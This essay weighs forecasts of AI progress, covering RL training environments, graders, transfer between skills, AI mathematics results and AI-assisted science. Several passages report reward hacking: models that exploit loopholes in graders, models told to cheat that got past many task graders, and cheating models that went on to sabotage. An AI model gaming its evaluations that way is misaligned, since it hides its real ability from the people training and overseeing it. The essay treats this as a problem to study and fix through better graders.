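There is no public figure for sales of environments alone. The big suppliers also sell other training data, such as experts' ratings of a model's answers. Mercor, one of the largest, took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, 91% of it from AI developers, and it pays about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors. These figures come from a report by The Information that 茄子 (2026) relays in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* ("The AI 'data factory' behind OpenAI and Anthropic"). Inc. Russia, citing TechCrunch, puts annualized gross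 revenue at $2 billion for Mercor, $1 billion for Handshake and $500 million for Micro1. Micro1's figure was $100 million eight months earlier. Mercor bought the environment startup Deeptune in July (Dina, 2026, *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*) and raised another $750 million in November (PYMNTS, 2026, *Mercor Raises $750 Million for AI Training Platform*).

Lambert advises Mercor, so he is criticizing an industry that pays him. That makes his complaint about quality more believable, but it is also a reason to be somewhat cautious about his view that the faults are easy to fix.

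Barber and Denain found that most individual tasks cost between $200 and $2,000. One supplier, Mechanize, estimates that a lab then spends about $2,400 on computing power to train on each task, so a $1,000 task would cost $3,400 in all. If three in ten tasks turned out to be useless, each useful one would cost about $4,900, but many skills are worth far more than that to a company with billions in revenue. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent at least $5.9 billion on computing power for training, research and internal use, according to an estimate in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Spending $1 billion a year on environments would come to $500 million over six months, about a twelfth of that amount.

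A model can still learn from a flawed environment. The training update compares attempts with one another, so a grader that makes random mistakes will favor the better attempts on average. The average score of Zarov and colleagues' model on 16 benchmarks it had not trained on rose from 46.3% to 51.8% during the same run that exposed those faults. Rajan cites a preregistered experiment on short Python problems in which leaky tests changed the score on unseen problems by only 0.20 points.

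Errors that reward one particular trick are more dangerous, because the model will find the trick and RL will reinforce it. Zarov and colleagues also point to earlier research in which models that learned to cheat in coding environments went on to worse behavior, including sabotage. A lab that looked only at benchmark scores could easily miss this behavior.

### Environments that models build

Language models can now write environments cheaply. *ClawEnvKit* (2026) turns a request such as "10 email management tasks, medium difficulty" into working tasks. One model interprets the request, a second writes the task, its data and its scoring rules, and a third checks the result. The system produced 1,040 environments for $80, about eight cents each. Other systems specialize in software, including one, described in *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), that uses separate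 agents to set up a project, write its tests and write the problem statement.

An eight-cent task can't replace a $2,000 one if nobody can complete it. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) found that agents could complete only 48.6% of the tasks in web environments written by a language model without further checks. According to *AutoGym* (2026), systems that generate tasks this way typically write the task before establishing that it has a checkable solution. *Envs-FORGE* (2026) addresses this by requiring its model to write a reference solution along with each task, and the task enters training only if that solution earns the full reward.

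Checks like this seem to matter more than the number of tasks. In *CodeMidas* (2026), a model trained on 5,545 filtered coding tasks did better than one trained on about 8,000 unfiltered tasks with the same settings. *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes an environment about broken training runs. In an early version, a rule that only looked for keywords scored a perfect 1.000 because the prompts gave away the answers. After a repair, the same rule scored 0.296.

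Repairing graders automatically is harder than finding their faults. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) describes an audit in which models instructed to cheat got past the graders of 409 of 1,860 command-line tasks. In the same project, one model repeatedly attacks a grader while another fixes it. Rajan reports that this cut the success rate of Claude Opus 5's attacks on one benchmark from 69.9% to 12.1%. But when Rajan had a model write new tests to block known cheats, 61.9% of those tests also rejected the correct solution. Only one of the seven tasks that a judging model then declared repaired had actually been fixed.

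Running the code solved most of that problem. Rajan kept a new test only if the correct solution passed it and the wrong one failed, and got working tests for 290 of 324 wrong fixes. People can do this fairly quickly too. The maintainers of the benchmark SWE-bench Pro repaired or retired 480 of its 731 tasks in 404 engineer hours, or about 50 minutes each. Afterwards, Rajan's attacks still worked on 23 of 100 tasks he sampled.

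So Lambert is probably right that the faults can be fixed, at least in software, though the work keeps going because each stronger model finds new loopholes. But the best fixes all require a correct solution that a lab can run, which isn't possible for a business plan or a hiring decision.

### Whether practice carries over

Better graders for software could still help elsewhere if practice in one field improves a model's work in others. Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents*, using 363 office tasks that involved spreadsheets, calendars, files and web browsers but no software engineering. They trained an open model, Qwen3.5-122B, to imitate 3,000 good attempts by another model, then ran RL on the same tasks. Afterwards it solved 26.3% of the 731 software repairs in SWE-Bench Pro, up from 20.5%.

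The team's comparison of the attempts suggests why. After training, the model ran a formal test in 73.3% of its software repairs, up from 37.5%, and added an average of 112 lines of code, down from 416. It had apparently learned to work more carefully. However, the team ran the full training only once, and their design can't separate the effects of imitation and RL. They also work for Surge AI, which sells training tasks.

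Surge's later experiment, the source of the coding task above, trained Kimi K2.7 Code with RL alone on 1,700 coding and command-line tasks. The model improved on all six outside benchmarks, four of which came out after Surge had collected its training tasks. On SWE-Marathon, where the tasks are to build complete systems that take hours, its success rate rose from one in 20 to five in 20. Before the training, the model's typical failed attempt on another benchmark already passed 86% of the checks for the requested change. The researchers conclude that the model mostly had the knowledge already, and that what transferred was "a way of finishing work".

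Studies by researchers who don't sell training tasks have had more mixed results. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) trained small models in one environment at a time and tested them in others. Most improved, but a 7-billion-parameter model trained in BabyAI, a grid world with simple instructions, became much worse at shopping in a simulated online store.

| Practice | Test | Before | After |
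|---|---|---|---|
| Office tasks (Surge, August) | New office tasks of the same kind | 10.0% | 27.5% |
| Office tasks (Surge, August) | Software repairs, SWE-Bench Pro | 20.5% | 26.3% |
| Office tasks (Surge, August) | Command-line work, Terminal-Bench 2 | 44.9% | 47.7% |
| Coding and command-line tasks (Surge, October) | Software repairs, SWE-Bench Pro | 60.1% | 64.8% |
| Coding and command-line tasks (Surge, October) | Complete systems, SWE-Marathon | 5.0% | 25.0% |
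| Grid world, BabyAI | Online shopping, WebShop | 28.59 | 10.25 |

It is hard to predict which skills will carry over to other tasks. In *REASONING GYM* (2025), a small model that practised games barely improved at the games but got 21.8% better at algebra. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) found that practice in mathematics helped with puzzles but hurt coding. Transfer may depend partly on pretraining. The survey *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026) reports strong transfer in mathematics, code and science, which pretraining covers heavily, and very little in abstract logic, which it covers thinly. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) finds that environments teach more general skills when they give the agent a lot of information to sort through and require complex planning.

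The August experiment also shows how a model can become more capable and more jagged at once. The model gained 17.5 points on new tasks of the kind it had practised, 5.8 on software repairs and 2.8 on command-line work. Points on different tests aren't strictly comparable, but the practised ability seems to have improved more than the others. *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation* (2026) offers a mathematical theory of this effect. It treats training as a limited budget of changes to the network and proves that concentrating the budget on a few abilities makes the gains uneven by at least a certain amount. Other abilities can still improve if they share enough structure with the ones being trained.

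### Problems that people can state

Lambert accepts that current methods solve problems people can state, but he sees no "magical level of generalization" beyond them in most partly verifiable fields, where a computer can check only some of what matters. For example, a program might confirm every figure in a market report but be unable to judge whether the report's recommendation is sensible. Lambert treats recent progress as an exception in mathematics, where a proof checker can verify the whole result.

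Surge's results count somewhat against Lambert, because the coding model also improved on tasks much harder than those it could do before. Its score on Terminal-Bench 3 rose from 1.4% to 12.1%. But someone had specified each of those tasks and written a grader for it, so the experiments in the table can't show what happens on tasks without a grader.

*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) tested this more directly. It varied the questions a model practised on separately from how the training program scored its answers. Neither made much difference to performance in mathematics and code. A model that practised on ordinary chat questions, with a reward model (a network that predicts which answer people would prefer) scoring its answers, did nearly as well at mathematics as one that practised mathematics. On open-ended questions, models trained with a reward model kept improving, while those trained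 with a verifier soon stopped, whatever questions they practised on.

This fits Lambert's view that practice on verifiable tasks alone has limited reach, although the models were small, answered in a single turn and didn't reason at length. It also gives his critics some support, because training with a grader that only estimated people's preferences improved both kinds of ability.

### Reed's case against a private explosion

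Lambert doubts that AI will fully automate AI research. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Tom Reed (2026) assumes it will, but still doesn't expect general superintelligence to follow quickly. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Reed thinks an AI that improved itself inside a data center would keep improving on its tests without getting much better at the work the tests are meant to measure.

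He reasons that nobody becomes good at most things without practice, and he thinks AI is jagged mainly because its training data is uneven. AI companies don't have the data their models would need to practise most jobs. The internet is full of code, so a model that learns to predict code is learning to program. For most other work, the internet has only descriptions and advice. Reed compares this to training a chess program on commentary instead of games, and observes that Claude writes well about the card game Dominion but isn't great at playing it.

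Reed argues that for most tasks the relevant data doesn't exist at all, so the better algorithms people usually propose in reply, which would learn more from less data, would have nothing to learn from.

Reed doesn't think simulations can fill the gap either. AI researchers can't tell whether a simulation teaches a skill, he argues, if they have no access to what it simulates. Even in software, he notes, project maintainers would reject almost half of the AI-written fixes that automatic graders accept. His more speculative reason comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek. Whether a product is good depends on what millions of buyers choose to do, and that information doesn't exist until somebody offers them the product. Reed concludes that superintelligence outside coding can't arrive until companies use AI throughout the economy or AI labs rebuild parts of it themselves.

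Lambert's claim about practice is too strong. He wrote in May that he had seen no compelling evidence that RL produces more than piecemeal gains, but Surge's model has since improved at software after training on office work. Its pretraining data included plenty of code, though, so this doesn't show that a model could become good at a job without practice at it or records of it.

### Graders for every task, or learning on the job

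The best answer to Reed is that a grader doesn't have to be a perfect verifier, and that models could write good enough graders for nearly any task. Will Brown, who works for the RL infrastructure company Prime Intellect, describes several ways to do this in *Reinforcement Learning without Verifiable Rewards*. A language model can score the work against a list of criteria it has compiled from searches, or a simulation can replace a tool that is too slow or expensive to use. Checking work is often much easier than doing it, so the grader doesn't always have to be as capable as the model it trains. For example, a modest model can tell whether a travel plan fits a budget and leaves time to change trains.

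This could cover a large part of office work, and it would widen AI's abilities well beyond mathematics and code. It works less well for skills that experts can't put into words, because they can't give the model criteria to judge by. The judging model's mistakes are also harder to catch in work such as negotiation, which can't be rerun to check a judgment the way code can. In Rajan's study, the judging model was wrong in 38% of the cases that running the code could settle, even after a filter had removed the tests that rejected correct code.

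Models could also learn directly from the job. According to Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor built its Composer model by training an open model further and then specializing it for the way people use the product. Reed would have little reason to object, since he says this kind of deployment is necessary. He accepts that labs already learn from their own use of AI in coding and in some marketing, communications and legal work. The remaining disagreement is mostly about speed, and agents with millions of users may provide the experience models lack sooner than his essay implies.

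How soon a model could learn this way depends on how long it takes to find out whether its work was good. Zarov and colleagues' model improved over 200 rounds of updates. That many rounds would take less than seven months if each had to wait a day for results, but 200 years if each had to wait a year. Running thousands of projects side by side would make each round more informative but wouldn't shorten the wait. A lab could use early signs of success instead of the final result, but that brings back the risk of training for the wrong thing.

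People don't need 200 attempts at running a company to become good at it, so a better learning algorithm could greatly shorten the wait. Reed doubts that AI researchers could find one without a varied set of real problems to test it on, and points out that evolution produced ours that way. But evolution shaped human learning long before companies or calculus existed, and people can learn to handle both. An algorithm developed on software, games and office tasks might likewise carry over to new kinds of problems.

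If it doesn't, the projects lasting years that general superintelligence has to include will be the last to yield.

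## Mathematics as exception or first example

In 2024 the best language models could solve hardly any problems in a high-school mathematics competition. In 2025 they reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and by autumn 2026 they were settling questions that mathematicians had been unable to answer for decades. Patel describes this history in his November essay and expects AI research to follow the same course. Lambert treats mathematics as an exception, because a computer can check an entire proof but only parts of most other work.

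### The results of autumn 2026

In September OpenAI announced that it had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow and one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which each carry a $1 million prize. In his interview with Noam Brown, Patel says that a system of 10,000 agents used 130 billion tokens in 88 hours, which he compares to one person thinking full-time for 4,000 years. Each agent used 13 million tokens, or about 41 a second, which is an unremarkable speed, so the extra thinking came from the number of agents.

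A much larger batch followed on 6 October, when OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model and announced them in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and sorted the results into 372 groups, each with a solution or some progress. That is about 9% of the problems. But OpenAI published only the results it considered significant, so the model may also have solved some easier problems.

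Most of these results took far less effort than Navier–Stokes. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that each of them came from a single prompt to a single agent. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* puts the average at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking compute. If the failures used as much compute as the successes, each of the 372 groups took about 32 hours in all.

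Mowshowitz counts solutions to 90 of the top 500 open problems in mathematics. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* lists some of the best known. One is a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely a fast algorithm can approximate the answers to certain hard problems. Another settles the free group factor problem, a question about operator algebras that had been open since the 1940s. The model also proved that the Riemann zeta function, which encodes how the primes are spread out, has no zeros with a real part above 7/8.

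Lambert's essay came out three days after this release. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that Claude and Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis in November, after Lambert had written the essay. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that every nontrivial zero of the Riemann zeta function has real part 1/2. Mowshowitz adds that more proofs have followed quickly, some from Google.

The Riemann hypothesis is more famous than anything in the October release, but people had already stated that problem too. Lambert allows for superhuman ability in mathematics, so another celebrated proof doesn't refute his forecast. A similar success in a field where nobody can check the whole answer would seriously weaken it.

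### What a proof checker adds

One error can invalidate a proof. If an author gets each step right 99.9% of the time, a 1,000-step proof has only a 37% chance of being entirely correct. Expert review of a major result can take months or years, and few experts have time for hundreds of papers at once.

In the proof checker Lean, an author writes the theorem and every step of its proof in a formal language. A small program called the kernel then checks that each step follows from the ones before. A reader who trusts the kernel needs to check only that the formal statement and its definitions mean what they should. That matters when a proof is very long. The first Lean version of the Riemann hypothesis had 17.4 million lines, which Anthropic has since used Claude to cut to 76,000.

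OpenAI released Lean versions of many, but not all, of the October proofs. It warned that some of the others could contain mistakes, according to Free Press Journal, and promised to correct them quickly in new versions while keeping the old ones public.

Even a kernel can have bugs. Shapira, in *Jensen Huang Resigns, RSI Coming in 2027*, discusses one in Lean's kernel that let a user prove a false statement without any assumptions, and in ordinary logic everything follows from a falsehood. But developers can fix the kernel and recheck every stored proof, which they can't do with a human referee.

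A checker also makes it worthwhile to try the same problem many times. If each attempt has an independent chance *q* of success, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts works is

1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*

When *q* is 1%, at least one of 100 attempts succeeds 63% of the time, and at least one of 500 succeeds more than 99% of the time. Without a checker, someone would have to find the roughly five good proofs among the 500 attempts. Attempts by copies of one model aren't really independent, so the true gain is smaller. Brown also says that a group of agents is less efficient than one agent that has everything in its own context, but that one agent can take too long.

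Mathematics also has an unusually complete written record, including its definitions, its proofs and many of its open problems. Patel recalls asking Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, two years earlier why models that knew so many fields didn't connect ideas across them to make discoveries. Models now do this in mathematics, and Lambert expects them to do the same in biology and chemistry.

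### Patel's case that AI research comes next

In mathematics, AI models are much better at finding proofs and counterexamples than at building new theories. Patel quotes Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that AI can come up with powerful questions or find profound new fields of inquiry.

It also takes a long time to find out whether a new concept is useful. In June, Patel and Grant Sanderson, who makes the 3Blue1Brown mathematics videos, discussed how this can take a century. For example, Bernhard Riemann presented his geometry of curved spaces in 1854, and Einstein completed general relativity, its most famous application, in 1915. A model couldn't learn to invent such concepts from feedback that arrives 61 years later.

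Patel accepts Ord's description but emphasizes that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without any of those abilities. He then argues that AI research needs them less than mathematics does. Mathematicians want understanding, so settling a long list of conjectures is useful mainly for the theories it leads to. An AI lab wants to know whether a change makes training more efficient or the model smarter, and it can use a change that nobody understands. Patel notes that deep learning has advanced for about 15 years without much new theory. Persistently working through thousands of ideas would therefore help a lab far more than it would help mathematicians.

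His example is the transformer. Researchers had already identified attention, its central mechanism, before the 2017 paper. Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher and friend of Patel's, thinks someone could have invented the transformer two years earlier. If so, an AI that knew the literature and tried many combinations might have found it.

How long that would take depends on how many ideas the AI has to choose from. Suppose an invention consists of four existing ideas. A researcher who has narrowed the candidates to 20 has 4,845 combinations to try. With 100 candidates, there are about 3.9 million.

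| Candidate ideas | Combinations of four | Cost at $30 a run | Cost at $50,000 a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4,845 | $145,000 | $242 million |
| 100 | 3,921,225 | $118 million | $196 billion |

The lower price is for a small post-training run like those in PostTrainBench, and the higher one is for OpenRSI's pretraining task. The table exaggerates the difficulty, because an agent wouldn't try combinations blindly and a good method often improves a little with each idea added. Still, shortening the list from 100 ideas to 20 cuts the work by a factor of about 800, and Lambert doubts that AI will quickly acquire the kind of intuition this requires. After the transformer succeeded, it became easy to see which ideas belonged on the short list.

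Earlier in 2026, Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away, but his argument has led him to expect it by 2030. He also relies on METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has sped up. He thinks automated AI researchers will make as much progress in a single year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6.

GPT-3 appeared in 2020, so that means about six years of progress in one. During those years the labs improved their methods, but they also used far more computing power. Epoch AI reports that the computing power used in the largest training runs grows fivefold a year, which compounds to more than 15,000-fold over six years. To fit that progress into one year, better methods would have to make up for a missing factor of about 3,000. This comparison is crude, because some new methods, such as reasoning, gave models abilities that more pretraining alone might not have.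 But mathematics offers no precedent for making up such a shortfall, since nobody had to train a larger model to check each new theorem.

### Christiano's version

Christiano makes the same comparison with more reservations. In a lecture in Toronto on 10 November, he said that AI had brought more advances in mathematics during October than the previous decade had, and asked what would follow if the same happened in machine learning. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports that he called machine learning "messier" than mathematics and more limited by computing power. But he added that machine learning gets much more attention and investment, because automating AI research is a major goal of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

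Money helps a lot with the limit on computing power, at least while the labs can find more chips to buy. It helps less with the messiness, because a lab can pay for more training runs and more careful measurements, but it can't buy a checker that determines whether a new model will be more useful to people.

Heavy investment also counts against Christiano's comparison, because thousands of well-paid people have already tried the obvious ideas in machine learning. Many open problems in mathematics had attracted few people, and Patel mentions that people may never have seriously attempted some of the Erdős problems that AI solved early in 2026. An AI that works hard on neglected problems will find some easy ones. Machine learning also has neglected ideas, such as methods that someone tested on a small model and then abandoned, but nobody knows how many of them work.

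Christiano says his numbers are uncertain. Two months before the lecture, he put the chance of a sustained acceleration at 50%. By November he had raised it to about two-thirds, based on data he had little confidence in, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026). He complained that the companies hold the most important information.

He also cited progress outside mathematics. The Center for AI Safety tests AI systems on freelance jobs that take a person about ten hours. The share they complete acceptably has risen from under 2% to around 40% in a year. This counts against treating mathematics as a lone exception. But a client specifies each job in advance, so the results are weak evidence of whether AI can choose research questions.

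In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), an interview published a week after the lectures began, Christiano estimated a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nothing slows development. He meant systems much better than humans at almost everything. So even Christiano, who takes the mathematical results as a severe warning, thinks the next year will probably pass without superintelligence. He and Lambert could both look right in late 2027, although Christiano would still expect superintelligence much sooner than Lambert does.

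### Everyday experience and the choice of metrics

On 24 November, Patel answered critics of his essay. One, a reader named Jim, wrote that he used AI at work every day and saw nothing like what Patel described.

Patel replied that current models are worse than people at almost everything, and that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't be his video editor. He expects AI to become superhuman first in fields with many measures that a computer can check, which he thinks include AI research, and then to use that ability to improve models generally. He points out that GPT-6 is also narrow, yet it does basically everything much better than GPT-3 did.

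This answers Jim, because poor performance in most offices is compatible with fast progress in one kind of research. It is less convincing about what happens afterwards. Patel's example suggests that all the progress from GPT-3 to GPT-6 wasn't enough to produce a competent video editor. Making that much progress again in a year would surely make the models better at editing, but he hasn't shown that it would make them better than the best editors, let alone the best people in every field.

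Cindy Wu argued on X that someone has to define a metric before an AI can improve it, and that turning a vague goal into a metric that models can't game is most of the work of building general AI. She also thought Patel had been too quick to assume that AI would produce the necessary data.

Patel's best example of a metric is prediction error on text the model hasn't seen. Labs can measure it easily, and pretraining is designed to reduce it. OpenAI has published how much a version of this measure, called perplexity, has improved over time, and wants other labs to do the same so that outsiders can judge the pace of progress. Patel is right that an AI could work on reducing this error for a long time without a person redefining the metric. That also supports Lambert's forecast for pretraining research, though, as he warns, a lower error doesn't always make a model more useful.

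Patel's other proposed metrics are weaker. One is how quickly a model masters an unfamiliar video game. This would measure something important, but once labs train on thousands of games to raise the score, it becomes harder to tell general learning from practice at games. Another is how fast an AI trained only on writing from before 1700 could work out general relativity. Such a model would lack Riemann's geometry and the theory of electromagnetism, so its task would be harder than Einstein's. If every version of the model fails, they all score zero, and nobody can tell which came closest. Counting solved mathematics problems works better because the problems range from easy to hard.

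Patel also argues that good learning methods tend to work outside the field where researchers developed them. Researchers designed the transformer to improve translation, and it also worked for general text and images. They first developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programs, and people now use them for many other tasks. This is a serious challenge to Lambert, because it suggests that a lab could improve a model's general abilities by working only on what it can measure. But people remember these methods because they spread. Many others improved results on one test and didn't help elsewhere, so a lab would still need to find out whether its own method worked more widely.

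Patel responded to the part of the objection about data with research. He and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, compared public pretraining datasets and model architectures from 2019 to 2026, which he estimates took between tens of thousands of dollars and $100,000 in computing. They found that better data accounted for more of the progress than better architectures did. The data had improved mainly because people had found better ways to filter it and to generate synthetic text. Machine-learning researchers can do that without being experts in anything else, so AI should be able to do it too.

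That is a good reply for pretraining, although it is based on public datasets and the leading labs keep theirs private. It doesn't cover the tasks and expert ratings that labs buy for post-training, and the labs probably wouldn't spend so much on those if their own researchers could write them all. Cindy Wu's objection is therefore strongest for the professions where Patel expects superintelligence to arrive last.

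### How closely the two fields match

| | Mathematics | AI research | Whose case it helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of a trial | About three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing for a typical October result | From about $30 for a small post-training run to $50,000 for a modest pretraining run, and far more at full size | Lambert, mostly at large scale |
| Delay before feedback | A computer can check a formal proof as soon as an agent has written it | Minutes for the speed of a program, hours for a small model, often months for the largest | Lambert |
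| Clarity of success | The proof passes or fails | Clear for speed, noisy for prediction error, disputed for usefulness | Patel in pretraining, Lambert in most post-training |
| From small scale to large | A proof covers every case in the theorem | A method can win on small models and lose on large ones | Lambert |
| Value of a result nobody understands | Limited, since mathematicians want the ideas behind it | High, if it makes the model better | Patel |

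The difference in cost between the fields is smaller than it first appears. A lab that tried 4,000 ideas at $50,000 each, to match the number of problems in OpenAI's October release, would spend $200 million. Anthropic spent about thirty times as much on computing for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. Patel is right here as long as small runs are informative, since nobody can afford 4,000 attempts at the size of a flagship model.

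Delay is harder to overcome with money. If an experiment takes a week and the next one depends on its result, a lab gets 52 rounds in a year, no matter how many agents it has. The agents that solved Navier–Stokes would have finished within the first week. Running many experiments side by side helps, but it can't replace a long series in which each result suggests the next question. Six years of progress can fit into one only if everything AI can't speed up, including the wait for large training runs, takes less than one of those six years.

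Noise in the results creates a problem that mathematicians with a proof checker don't have. Suppose a lab tests 4,000 ideas, of which 100 work, and keeps any that score two standard deviations above the baseline. About 2.3% of the 3,900 useless ideas, or 89, will pass by luck. If the test catches 80 of the 100 good ideas, more than half of the 169 ideas that pass don't work. But a second independent test of those 169 would leave about 64 good ideas and two bad ones. A careful lab can run that second test, so noise alone isn't enough to support Lambert's case.

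Usefulness is a deeper problem, because repeating a test doesn't help if it measures the wrong thing. A clear measure doesn't guarantee new ideas either. Epoch AI's agents had a score to improve and invented almost nothing. Mathematicians had supplied the question in nearly every success of the autumn, and in AI research, choosing the question is often the researcher's contribution. Patel's reply that labs can do without that contribution is most persuasive for improvements to the current kind of model, which Lambert already expects AI to find.

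The last difference is about scale. Small cases can mislead mathematicians too. For example, a standard formula called the logarithmic integral slightly overestimates the number of primes in every range that anyone has counted. J. E. Littlewood proved in 1914 that it also underestimates the number infinitely often, in ranges far too large to count. Mathematicians can avoid being misled because a proof covers all the numbers at once. AI researchers have only scaling laws, which they fit to a series of smaller models and extend to a larger one. They find out whether the prediction was right when they train the larger model.

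## Science and office work

Lambert's forecast already allows for superhuman AI in mathematics and coding, so the mathematical proofs of autumn 2026 fit within it. Superhuman ability in any other field would be harder to fit, at least if people would pay for that ability. Science and office work are the obvious places to look for it.

There are three standards for judging an AI system's work. The system is useful if people get more done with it, even counting the time they spend checking and fixing its work. It is as good as a professional if a client would accept its work as readily as a professional's. It is superhuman only if it beats the best experts. General superintelligence would have to beat them at all computer work, but a company can earn a lot from a system that meets only the first standard.

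### Connections between separate literatures

Lambert expects models to find many connections between small fields in biology and chemistry. Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, found one in 1986 just by reading papers. He was reading about Raynaud's syndrome, which makes the small blood vessels in the fingers and toes close up in the cold. Researchers had reported that patients often had thick blood and platelets that clumped easily, and others in a separate field had reported that fish oil makes blood flow more easily and platelets less sticky. Swanson found no paper that connected these findings, so he proposed fish oil as a treatment for Raynaud's.

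Researchers now call this literature-based discovery. The searcher starts with a disease, lists the bodily changes that go with it, looks in other fields for something that reverses those changes, and checks that nobody has already made the connection. The direction of each effect matters, because a substance that thickened the blood would share just as many keywords with Raynaud's and might make it worse. Early software mostly counted shared terms, so people had to read the papers themselves, but a language model can read the claims in them.

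A connection found in published papers is still only a hypothesis. In a small controlled trial published in 1989, fish oil delayed attacks in people who had Raynaud's on its own, but not in people whose Raynaud's came from another disease. Swanson had been at least partly right, but fish oil never became the standard treatment.

A thousand subfields make 499,500 pairs to search for connections. If a model could search each pair for a dollar, the whole search would cost about $500,000. Laboratory tests of one idea from every pair, at $50,000 each, would cost about $25 billion. The value of the search therefore depends on how well the model judges which few ideas deserve a test.

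Anthropic's testing suggests this judgement is weak. In one exercise, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, teams used Claude Mythos 5.2 to write reports on a biological or a rare-earth scenario within 16 hours. Graders estimated that reproducing the reports without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for reports written with the earlier Opus 5.5. But no report has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic found the model highly capable at reviewing literature but poor at judging novelty. The model cited only loosely relevant papers and treated small variations on existing work as more original than they were.

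Lambert calls models superhuman at searching the literature and making these connections. The exercise supports his claim about searching, where no person could keep up, much more than his claim about connections. Finding new connections requires recognizing when a connection is new.

### Hypotheses that met a laboratory

A case from 2025 shows how hard it is to separate an AI's contribution from other people's. José Penadés and colleagues at Imperial College London wanted to know how identical small pieces of DNA, which spread between bacteria inside protein shells, could turn up in so many species. Their unpublished laboratory work had shown that the shells pick up tails from different viruses, and that the tail determines which bacteria they can enter. The team then described the problem to Google's AI co-scientist, a system of agents built on the Gemini model. Within two days, it ranked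 the same explanation first.

The team had chosen the question, done every experiment and supplied the background, including a 2023 paper on how these pieces of DNA take tails from viruses. Penadés has said that all the parts of the answer were already in print, and that the system put them together. This is very close to what Swanson did and is a good example of what Lambert predicts, though the team could recognize the right answer only because they already had it.

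In May 2025, the non-profit FutureHouse announced Robin, an AI system that had worked on an unanswered research question. People chose the disease, the dry form of age-related macular degeneration, which damages sight. Robin read the literature and proposed helping cells at the back of the eye clear away debris. It suggested existing drugs that might do this, people tested them on cells in dishes, and Robin analyzed the results and chose what to try next. It selected ripasudil, which doctors in Japan prescribe for glaucoma. Robin also proposed a follow-up experiment, which pointed to a gene that might explain the drug's effect.

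So Robin did most of the thinking and people did all of the laboratory work. However, a result in a dish doesn't show that a drug works in patients, and other scientists had already suggested related drugs for macular degeneration. Both cases come from organizations that were announcing a new system and could choose which results to show. The cases are decent evidence that AI can do what a good specialist does, but they don't show how often it succeeds.

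More recently, OpenAI reported that 35 of 322 proteins designed with GPT-6.2 (about 11%) attached to their targets in the laboratory, according to *OpenAI protein designs cross a threshold from prompt to lab* (Linford, 2026). Designing proteins is a different skill from explaining a disease, and a protein that binds to its target may still be useless or harmful as a drug. BindCraft, a program that researchers built specifically for this job, already had reported success rates of 10 to 100%, depending on the target. The OpenAI result is new because it comes from a general language model.

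Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 found a new way to predict the structure of a whole capsid, the protein shell that carries many gene therapies. It accurately modelled 28 of the 34 capsids it attempted, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. Such a method could be more valuable than any single hypothesis because biologists can reuse it.

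### A new era or a faster version of the old one

Lambert's example of a new era in science is cures for most cancers, which can at least be compared with past progress. According to the American Cancer Society, the US death rate from cancer fell by about a third between 1991 and 2022, or roughly 1.3% a year. At that pace the rate halves in about 50 years, and if AI tripled the pace, it would halve in about 17. That would save a vast number of lives, but most people would probably call it an acceleration rather than a new era.

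Death rates are a slow way to find out, since a new drug usually needs years of trials. Counting discoveries could be faster, as long as the count continues after the initial burst. Connections like Swanson's come from a backlog of published results. If AI mostly clears that backlog, the rate of discovery should rise sharply for some years and then fall to the rate at which laboratories produce new results. In a new era, AI's discoveries would lead to more experiments and discoveries, so the rate would keep rising after the backlog ran out.

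It would also help to know how long people would have taken without AI. Penadés's team reached its result before the AI did. If specialists usually turn out to be only a few months behind the AI, then AI is speeding science up without changing its direction. Answers to questions on which work had stalled for decades would be better evidence of something new. Mathematics has had several such answers since September, but laboratory science has had nothing comparable yet.

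### Fifty calculations in theoretical physics

Theoretical physics doesn't depend on waiting for experiments, so it is a good place to look for the next field to follow mathematics. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked specialists for the hardest problems possible and collected 50, all unpublished. Each problem had an answer that a computer could check and that was hard to guess. Contributors often took a calculation from one of their recent papers and changed the conditions.

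One problem concerns the Page time, a turning point in how information leaves a black hole. A published paper covers a similar case in five dimensions, but the problem is set in four. A solver has to find the paper, adapt its equations and write a program that handles the points where they break down. One of the paper's authors needed about a day. The team estimates that before modern agents, only a few other experts could have solved it, and that they would have needed several days.

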